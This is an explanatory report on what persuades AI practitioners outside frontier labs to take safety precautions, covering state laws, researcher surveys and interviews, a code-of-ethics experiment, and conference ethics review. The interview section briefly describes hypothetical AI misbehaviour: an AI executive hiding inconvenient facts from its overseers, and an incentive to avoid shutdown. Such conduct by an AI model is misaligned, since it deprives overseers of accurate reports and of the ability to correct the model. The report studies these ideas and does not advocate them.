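# What persuades AI practitioners outside frontier labs to adopt safety precautions

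## Who works outside the frontier labs, and how persuasion can be measured

Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most people who build, study or release AI systems work elsewhere, at universities, in startups, on volunteer projects or alone. They can also cause harm. A university group can publish a method that someone else turns into a weapon, and a single developer can release a program that thousands of people install before anyone has checked its security. A precaution is any step that makes such harm less likely, such as testing a system for misuse, filtering its training data, limiting who gets access, or reporting a flaw privately before publishing it.

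Nobody has a good count of practitioners outside the frontier labs, but their output gives an idea of the scale. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It also cites a 2024 figure from GitHub, where developers share code, of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects. By comparison, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, which is a written plan for managing risks as a company's models grow more capable.

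### Four groups and what they depend on

An academic career in machine learning depends largely on publishing papers at a few annual conferences, so their organizers can attach conditions to acceptance. Universities also have ethics boards, but these mostly look at harm to human participants, and a project that trains a model on public data may never come before one.

Independent developers have no employer to instruct them and usually no lawyer or safety team. They depend on their reputation among other developers and on the platforms that host their work, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. These platforms can take a project down or change the defaults for uploading and downloading files, and changing the defaults affects far more people.

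Open-source groups have some structure, but less than companies. Volunteers and a few paid staff write the code, and a small number of maintainers decide what goes in. The group needs its contributors' goodwill, hosting platforms and often some donated computing power. A contributor who dislikes a decision can copy the project and carry on without the maintainers, so a decision to hold something back binds only the people who agree with it.

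Startups depend on customers, investors and suppliers. The suppliers include the payment firm that processes subscriptions, the cloud company that rents them machines, and often a frontier lab whose model the product uses. Losing any of these can put a young company out of business. A startup is also a better target for a lawsuit than a hobbyist, because it has a registered address and some money.

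The same person can belong to several groups at once. A doctoral student may maintain an open-source library in the evenings and found a company on it a year later. What the person depends on in each role determines who has the leverage to persuade them.

### Why commitments and laws mostly pass them by

The frontier safety frameworks bind, at most, the companies that wrote them. Bengio and colleagues note that most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into law. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when it is safe to release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. One company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another publishes an equivalent model after minimal evaluation.

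The new laws decide whom they cover by size, usually measured by training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares measuring it to counting bead movements on an abacus.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the clearest example. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, counting its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents,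 and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The act requires none of this below 10^26 operations, which is a very high threshold for a university or a small company. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its own rules gives 10^23 operations as typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, and California's threshold is a thousand times higher. A small team that adapts someone else's very large model does not seem to fall under the act either, because the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

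The legislature exempted small developers on purpose. Its findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the compute threshold.

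According to the New York State Senate's text, New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Its civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also adopted both thresholds, according to the same law firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

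The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models, but it too leaves out most small developers. Under the European Commission's guidance, which predates the act's May 2026 amendment, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. Its provider then has duties under the act. Above 10^25 operations, the act presumes "systemic risk" and adds testing, incident reporting and security requirements. Open-source models below 10^25 are exempt from some of the documentation duties. People who adapt an existing model become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, that means more than 10^24, or ten times the general-purpose threshold. Hardly any hobbyists or academic labs fine-tune on that scale.

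These thresholds may change. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law's effect. But under the California act, the department must keep the definitions fitted to frontier developers, so a revision seems more likely to raise the compute threshold as models grow than to cover a student with a rented server.

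Copyright, liability for harm and criminal law apply to startups and students as they do to anyone else. But practitioners outside the frontier labs mostly lack a specific duty to consider dangerous capabilities before a release, which is when precautions matter most for open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, that users can remove its safeguards cheaply, and that licence terms are hard to enforce. Their example is the alleged military use in China of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it. The decision therefore falls to the developer, and anyone who wants a precaution taken has to persuade the developer before release.

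### Means of persuasion

"Persuasion" has a broad sense here. It covers reasoning with people and also rules, technical defaults and commercial pressure. Eight means come up repeatedly in attempts to get outside practitioners to take precautions:

- Argument: somebody gives practitioners reasons to believe that their work could cause harm, and hopes they will act on those reasons.
- Peer opinion: practitioners notice what colleagues they respect do and criticise, and adjust their own work to keep those colleagues' good opinion.
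- A publication rule: a conference or journal turns away papers that lack some required step, so authors take the step in order to publish.
- A default setting: a platform or software library makes the safer option the one that people get if they do nothing.
- An incident: visible harm, or a narrow escape, convinces developers that the risk is real and could happen to them.
- A customer's demand: a buyer refuses to sign until the seller can show a particular safeguard.
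- A payment firm: a card network or payment processor threatens to cut off a company's income unless it removes certain content or features.
- A law: a government attaches a penalty or a liability to leaving the precaution out.

If arguments, peer opinion and incidents work, they do so by changing what people believe or care about. Rules, customers, payment firms and laws can work on someone who remains unconvinced, because they change the consequences of refusing. Defaults can work without changing anyone's mind or threatening a penalty. In practice, these influences occur together. For example, an incident brings press coverage, the coverage worries customers, and a legislator drafts a bill. A developer who adds a safeguard during this time may not know which influence led to the decision.

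### Compliance on paper and change in practice

Suppose a conference requires an ethics statement from 100 researchers, each submitting one paper. Ninety-five write one. Ten of the 100 also change their work, some by removing personal information from a dataset and others by deciding to give their model only to people who apply for access. (These numbers are invented.) The adoption rate is 95% if the organisers count statements, but 10% if they count altered data and release plans.

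The first figure measures compliance on paper, which means meeting a requirement in text without necessarily changing the work described. The second measures change in practice, which means an observable difference in data, methods, access, release or testing. Both figures are correct, but the first is much easier to obtain. A short program can search 100 papers for a heading, whereas finding out whether an author altered a dataset takes a comparison of versions or an interview. Published success rates therefore tend to measure compliance on paper.

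A statement may still warn a reader or give a reviewer something to object to. But it is a different outcome from a safer dataset, and a high score on one is little evidence of a high score on the other. The largest companies also have a gap between what they publish and what they do. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. California's legislators seem to have had this gap in mind, since AGORA's text of SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it.

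### Why cause is hard to establish

Even the 10% overstates what the conference's rule achieved if some of those ten authors would have made the change anyway. If six in 100 authors at a similar conference without the rule made the same sort of change, the rule would account for only about four of the ten. Researchers almost never have such a comparison, because a rule usually applies to every author from the same day, a platform switches its default for all users, and news of an incident reaches everyone within hours.

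Before-and-after comparisons are unreliable when the people in a field change this quickly. GitHub's count of generative AI projects grew by 98% between 2023 and 2024, according to figures cited by Özcan and colleagues, so surveys of developers in those two years would have covered rather different populations. Comparing volunteers with everyone else is no better, because a developer who accepts a free security review probably cared about security already. The sound method is to introduce a measure for some people first, ideally chosen at random, and for the rest later.

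People also take precautions that they never document. A researcher may drop a hazardous category from a training set, or a developer may spend a weekend attacking their own software, without writing it down. Nothing like California's reporting duty applies to them, and some have a reason not to document their work, since describing exactly what they filtered out would tell others what to look for. If a model's documentation doesn't mention misuse testing, an outsider can rarely tell whether nobody tested it or nobody recorded the test. A count of precautions based on public records will be too low.

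Abandoned projects are even harder to detect, because a team that stops a project it considers too risky will usually publish nothing about it. In the example, three more authors might have read the new rule, reconsidered and never submitted. They would not be among the 100, though their decisions could matter more than all 95 statements. Or those three might have disliked the paperwork and sent the same risky papers to another conference, and the first conference's figures would be the same either way.

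The choice of denominator also matters, because many projects need no precaution, such as a proof that an algorithm converges or a model that sorts photographs of leaves. If only 20 of the 100 papers carried a risk worth acting on, and all ten changes were among those 20, the adoption rate among papers that needed a precaution is 50%. Dividing by every paper or every model understates adoption, sometimes by a lot. The same problem arises on Hugging Face at a much larger scale. Among its ten most downloaded text-generation models in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others, and size remains a rough guide to what a model can do. Measuring a safeguard's adoption across all 200,000 models would count trivial experiments alongside powerful systems.

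If the denominator includes only projects that needed the precaution, somebody must decide which projects those are. Developers or critics can change the list to make adoption look higher or lower. It is better to give the rates for all projects and for those on the list, and to say who drew up the list and how.

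## Arguments and codes of ethics presented directly to researchers and developers

Anyone can try to argue a researcher into taking a precaution, because this requires no control over the researcher's publications, hosting or income. A few people have tried it with machine learning researchers and recorded the results. Others have tested whether a written code of ethics changes software developers' decisions. Most of their data is about opinions and intentions, and very little is about what people did afterwards.

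### The Gates interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and the risks of advanced AI. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked only in academia, and 38 were doctoral students.

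Gates cold-emailed randomly selected conference authors but recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, so the resulting sample was not random. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so it probably didn't attract people who were already worried, but Gates thought it favoured sociable people with time to spare.

Gates asked interviewees when, if ever, humanity would build AI general enough to do the work of a scientist or a chief executive, and then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Gates's example was an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and learns to leave inconvenient facts out of its memos.

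Opinion was split on both arguments. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the first argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so a fair number did both. For the second argument, 55 people called it valid and 51 called it invalid. Some objectors expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development or catch it in testing before release. Others said that humans are badly aligned with one another too, or that nobody would design a system with such an objective. Seventeen people considered misuse by humans a bigger problem. These conversations took place before ChatGPT was released, and objections that relied on the weakness of early 2022 systems are less convincing now.

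In late July, Gates emailed yes-or-no questions to 86 of the 97, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

The 15% is an upper limit on the share who took a precaution at work, and the true share could be zero. The question did not ask what the action was, so someone who had started reading alignment papers could truthfully answer yes. Respondents also reported their own behavior to the person who had interviewed them, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed.

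Agreement with the arguments was a poor predictor of who acted. Nine of the 47 respondents who had accepted the first argument reported a new action, compared with three of the other 35. But for the second argument, five of the 46 who had accepted it reported one, compared with seven of the other 36. None of the 13 people who had expressed some interest in working on alignment during the interviews later reported doing anything new. These groups are too small to prove much, but the results don't support the idea that convincing people of the arguments leads them to act.

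Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered experienced machine learning professionals one-to-one calls about AI safety. By its own account, Arkose spoke with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, for 37 minutes on average, and then closed for lack of funding. About half gave feedback straight after the call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. In an earlier breakdown of 86 responses, most of the reported acceleration was modest. Arkose put it at up to three months for 61.6% of respondents, while three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of trajectory. Arkose was also trying to move people into safety research, which is a different goal from getting them to take precautions in their existing work.

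### Which texts researchers like

Gates also tested written arguments in a small pilot study with Collin Burns, reported in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). About 28 authors from major machine learning conferences read eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

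A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ranked first. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models, came next. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard ranked second to last, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. Gates and Burns thought both were great, but their readers preferred technical material by machine learning researchers, disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

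The ranking is uncertain. Everyone received the texts in the same order and knew who had written them, so the ratings may partly reflect that order and the authors' reputations. One reader calculated that the difference in liking between the top two texts (5.7 and 5.4) could easily be due to chance. Gates also wrote the rating sheet and had a text in the comparison, though participants seemed quite willing to criticise.

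A bigger problem with using the ranking to choose arguments is that readers can like a text because it leaves out whatever they would dispute. Several commenters on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely argue for catastrophic risk. Nobody asked the participants whether a text had changed their minds, and one commenter suggested asking this instead of whether they agreed with it.

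Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, objected to what they called a "risky presupposition" that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. The commenter argued that knowledgeable researchers might have good reasons for their different priorities, and that those reasons were worth finding out. Gates pointed to the interviews as an attempt to do that.

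There was a similar dispute on LessWrong, the other forum where the results were posted. One participant had suggested introducing the subject through uncontroversial ideas and letting researchers reach the harder conclusions themselves. A second was alarmed that the technique would work just as well for a false claim. The first replied that directing people's attention to a topic leaves them free to notice a mistake and reject the argument.

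That defence is reasonable, but it only concerns how persuasion is conducted. The ratings don't measure whether the arguments are sound. A text can be persuasive and wrong, and Carlsmith's low score doesn't refute him. The readers' request for evidence also deserves an answer on its merits, because it may be a fair criticism of the case for existential risk that better presentation would not address.

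### Familiarity and concern

Some researchers may be unconcerned about existential risk from AI because they have never properly encountered the arguments for it. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe), surveying 111 people who had published in machine learning, studied it at graduate level or worked in it. Most respondents were academics, and roughly one in ten of the people Field emailed took part.

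Field asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

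Concern rises with familiarity, but only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in answers that familiarity accounts for, roughly 5%.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between familiarity and concern can't establish that, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read the safety literature and learn its vocabulary. Recruitment may also have contributed to the correlation. Field found most of the safety researchers in the sample through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and their work makes them likely to know the concepts and worry about the risks. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for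 academics. Even a small group that differs this much from everyone else can produce a correlation of this size in a sample of 111.

Respondents could also agree with an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of them agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to the thesis of instrumental convergence, but most of them barely knew that term.

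Field's survey also included a better test of causation, an experiment that randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: a piece on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article on blocking misuse, which did not discuss existential risk and served as the baseline. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and responses were similar across the four readings.

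This is weak evidence that arguments fail. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and an experiment that small would detect only a large shift. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also a poor substitute for taking a course. Still, this was the only part of the survey that randomly assigned what people read, and it provides no evidence that a short text will make researchers concerned.

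In the same survey, 77% of respondents already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought those risks were overstated.

### What researchers said about publication in 2019

Majorities also favoured caution in an earlier survey. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). OpenAI was then still withholding the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and a few months earlier others had persuaded a student who had built a replica not to release it.

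Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it, though only 20% agreed strongly. Sixty-eight percent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey, but the two surveys defined safety differently, which may explain part of the rise.

The answers about openness are more useful for anyone asking a researcher to hold something back. In 2019, 84% of respondents said that authors must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly. Norms may have changed in the seven years since, so these figures are not reliable evidence of current opinion.

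Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. But respondents risked nothing by saying this in a survey, and nobody checked later whether any of them had faced the choice.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

A code of ethics is meant to persuade practitioners by stating what is expected of everyone in their profession. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, has had one since 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decision making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

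Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company based its culture on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and got a link to the full text. The control group learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, most of them based on dilemmas that developers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The vignettes covered topics such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers.

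The code made no statistically significant difference to responses to any vignette, for students or professionals. Two students neither opened the full code nor stayed on the background page for at least 30 seconds, and excluding them did not change the results.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Many answers could therefore have improved, but those who had seen the code were no less willing to write the software.

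The null result has limits, though. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder, and both might be better than saying nothing about ethics. The experiment could also have missed moderate effects. In a vignette about user data, 56% of all participants who saw the code picked one particular option, compared with 42% of the control group. That difference may be due to chance, since it is one of the larger gaps among 11 vignettes, but a bigger study could have tested this. McNamara and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured what people intended to do in a fictional company.

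When asked whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them would write the cheating software, compared with about a quarter of the other students. The researchers suggest that linking a decision to a notorious example may work better than a code of ethics. However, the study did not assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have been more careful people.

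The experiment was a looser replication of a 1998 study of business students, which had also found no effect. Other business ethics research has had mixed results, with several studies finding fewer unethical choices when a code was present. No one seems to have published a direct replication of the ACM experiment since. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) groups it with other work that reached similar conclusions, including interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups. Developers there sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to address them in their products. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites research saying that codes often lack guidance a developer can act on, which is a likely explanation.

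### From changed belief to changed conduct

More recent studies still mostly measure attitudes. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), small groups discussed the ethics of technology design with AI agents. Afterward, participants' questionnaire scores for noticing ethical issues and reasoning about consequences were more than one standard deviation higher than before. These gains are very large, but people who have just spent a session on ethics know which answers look better.

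*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned students in a compulsory introductory programming course to one of four versions of a lab on using AI ethically. Brief instruction improved how students prompted chatbots when they wanted to learn. However, this change required almost no sacrifice from the students and had no bearing on whether their work could harm anyone.

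Experiments on working practitioners are rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies involving people who build AI in companies, and only two used a controlled experiment. Interviews were by far the most common method. The reviewers conclude that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, but that many still need training, organisational support, and tools suited to their daily work to act on it.

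That fits what Gates heard in 2022. Almost all of the interviewees who showed some interest in alignment said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or an incentive. A general argument about risk gives people like them, and like the Finnish developers, no next step. The programming students, by contrast, had learned something they could use in their next prompt. Asking researchers to take one specific precaution just before they release something would probably achieve more than asking them to be concerned, but nobody appears to have tested this on people who release models. A conference could test it fairly cheaply by sending such a request to a random half of its authors and comparing what the two halves put online.

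## Ethics requirements at machine learning conferences

Conferences can enforce ethics requirements because they decide which papers to accept. Since 2020, the leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), have used that power to make authors or reviewers consider the harm a paper could do. Authors nearly always supply the text that a conference requires. They seem to change their research much less often, though the best study of this has some large gaps.

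### The broader impact statement of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society. The new rules, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, also let the organisers reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good its science.

The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it was not applicable. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the official guidance as limited, and cites research in which authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed and wanted to see examples.

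*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. About 90% of authors made some attempt at a statement and 185 opted out, mostly with a line such as "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. The average statement was 169 words, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337.

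Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, but it fits the findings of Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 of the statements closely and found that some authors left out negative effects or wrote that there were none. Bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%.

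In a survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues, nearly half of the respondents finished their statement in under an hour, and few needed two hours or more. Sixteen percent sought outside help. Some respondents who supported the rule said that thinking the question through was the most valuable part. That is plausible, but an hour's thought about a finished paper is unlikely to change the experiments in it.

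In 2020, the clearest changes in practice came from a much smaller programme, in which NeurIPS let technical reviewers flag papers for an ethics check. The organisers' summary, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), lists 13 papers that received a full ethics review. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions. Some of the seven needed rewritten impact statements, and others needed changes to the work itself, such as removing a problematic dataset. The full reviews covered about one in 700 of the more than 9,400 submissions that year.

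### The checklist and the ethics reviewers

The compulsory statement lasted one year. In 2021 the programme chairs replaced it with a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and social impact, including a question on whether the paper discussed potential negative effects on society. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Any discussion of negative effects now counted towards the page limit. The chairs added a ninth page to make room, but Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could fill it with something else.

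Beygelzimer and colleagues also told authors that "no" was an acceptable answer to some questions, and told reviewers to reward openness about risks. This is sensible because authors who expect punishment will hide their concerns. It also means that an author who has not thought about harm can usually admit it without penalty.

The checklist has since grown to 16 questions. NeurIPS rejects any paper that arrives without it, shows the answers to reviewers and publishes the final version with the paper. For each question the author answers yes, no or n/a, and can add a sentence or two of justification. Two questions concern harm from the finished work:

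- Question 10 is whether the paper discusses potential negative effects on society, if that suits its scope. The guidance tells authors to consider harm from correct use, from wrong results and from misuse. An author who improves image generators should mention deepfakes, for instance, but the inventor of a general method for training neural networks need not.
- Question 11 is whether the authors have safeguards for releasing models "with a high risk for misuse", with pretrained language models as the example. The guidance suggests making users accept usage rules or restricting who can get the model. Authors who collected data from the internet should explain how they avoided releasing unsafe images.

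Suppose a university group has trained a language model and plans to put it online. The group can answer "yes" to question 11 and describe an application form for users, or answer "no" and explain why the model has no safeguards. It can also decide that the model isn't high-risk and answer "n/a". Safeguards need not conflict with the conference's reproducibility requirement, because the guidance on reproducibility allows access to be limited to registered users. But the "yes" answer describes a plan, and the checklist includes no later check that the form exists.

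A code of ethics with some firmer rules underlies the checklist. In its handbook for this year's conference, NeurIPS (2026) refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. It can investigate breaches even after the conference, and the penalties include withdrawing a paper's publication status and informing the authors' institutions.

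A reviewer who suspects a breach can flag the paper for specialist ethics reviewers, who advise on it but cannot reject it. In a call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and says the organisers invited researchers whose papers were rejected on ethical grounds in the past to revise and resubmit them.

Few ethics flags lead to a recommendation of rejection or conditional acceptance. NeurIPS reviewers flagged 474 submissions (4.37%) in 2022 and 502 (3.77%) in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023). The conference's account of the 2022 round lists 31 submissions with confirmed ethical issues. Of these, 25 were serious, and another four were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Authors therefore have far more reason to worry about technical review than ethics review.

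Other conferences have built similar systems. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, lists four that had taken steps by then, including ICLR. The security conference USENIX Security now requires an ethics section. At ICLR, reviewers tick a box to flag a paper. According to ICLR, the organisers of the 2023 conference went through 190 flagged papers and sorted them by type of concern. If authors had no legitimate right to their data, the case went to senior organisers and the conference's lawyers. Cases of offensive language and studies that posed obvious risks to human participants went to an ethics committee.

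Conditional acceptance is probably the strongest tool in these systems, because the conference can still reject a paper until the authors meet its conditions. In 2021, the language technology conference NAACL accepted seven papers on ethical conditions, mostly clarifications about human participants and the right to use data. Six of the seven were finally accepted, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*.

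### Stock answers

ICML also requires an impact statement, but its paper template supplies a sentence for authors who have nothing particular to report. They can use it to state, in substance, that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, none of which they need to highlight. This is sensible for a proof about convergence, but a paper on voice cloning can include the same sentence and fully meet the requirement.

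Nobody appears to have published a count of ICML papers that use the sentence, although a simple text search would produce one. The closest study, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), covers a smaller field. It reviews the ethics statements at two music technology conferences with different rules.

The first conference, ISMIR, offered authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024, and 37 of the 133 papers (28%) used it. Six of those only reported approval from a university ethics board and two avoided the subject, so 29 papers (22%) discussed a possible harm. The second, NIME, requires an ethics statement, and 49 of 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. Many were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines, and few covered anything beyond funding and how the authors recruited participants.

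NIME's organisers ask for exactly those things in their guidelines, so authors answered the question they were given and went no further. Nearly all authors respond when a statement is compulsory, but they cover only what the organisers thought to ask about. Organisers who want to hear about misuse therefore have to ask about it explicitly.

Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on music generation, most of which had at least one author from industry. Twelve had no ethics statement. Only two mentioned that their models might infringe copyright, compared with 13 of the 29 useful ISMIR statements. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging this risk in print. That would be rational, because a plaintiff's lawyer could cite an ethics statement in a lawsuit.

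### What happened to flagged papers at ICLR

Authors who answer a checklist or concede a point to a reviewer do not necessarily act on it. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether they do by following papers that reviewers had flagged and ICLR had not published. They chose ICLR because it releases all submissions and reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML release a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

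Nishi and colleagues began with 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of the submissions, and the annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. ICLR rejected or the authors withdrew 1,857 of these. Authors often change a paper's title or co-authors before resubmitting it, so Nishi and colleagues searched a large index of scholarly work for similar titles, names and abstracts. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601, read each one alongside the flagged submission it resembled, and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project.

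For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. For an objection to personal data, for example, they looked for changes to that data or to who could access it. A new paragraph acknowledging the privacy risk counted as a change of wording.

| Change between the flagged paper and the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
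| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1.1% |

The bottom three rows show the 76 papers (17%) in which the work itself changed. Researchers removed identifying details, obtained consent or ethics board approval, added safety evaluations, or changed who could get the data. They did not change the methods or procedures in the other 370 papers.

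Nishi and colleagues then read the full review history of 25 cases. ICLR authors can reply to their reviewers in a rebuttal, and reviewers can raise their scores in response. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but some of those concessions were missing from the version they submitted elsewhere. Authors have more incentive to make such concessions during review than to keep them afterward. An author who promises to remove names from a dataset may get a higher score from the reviewer who complained. Once the paper has failed at ICLR, that reviewer has no more influence over it, and the next conference's reviewers may never notice the names. Nishi and colleagues do not count how many of the 25 cases involved a dropped concession, so their evidence does not show how common this is.

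The histories also suggest why authors might not take an ethics flag very seriously. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case the reviewer who raised it gave the paper a 6 while the others gave it 4s and 5s, so its authors needed to win over the reviewers who had no ethical objection.

Three authors agreed to an interview. One had mostly added a table and some metrics before resubmitting, and described peer reviews as "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but barely changed the methods and results, and compared the process to a coin flip. The third had done more, recruiting 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, but had also cut the part reviewers disliked and saw the main criticism as one of presentation.

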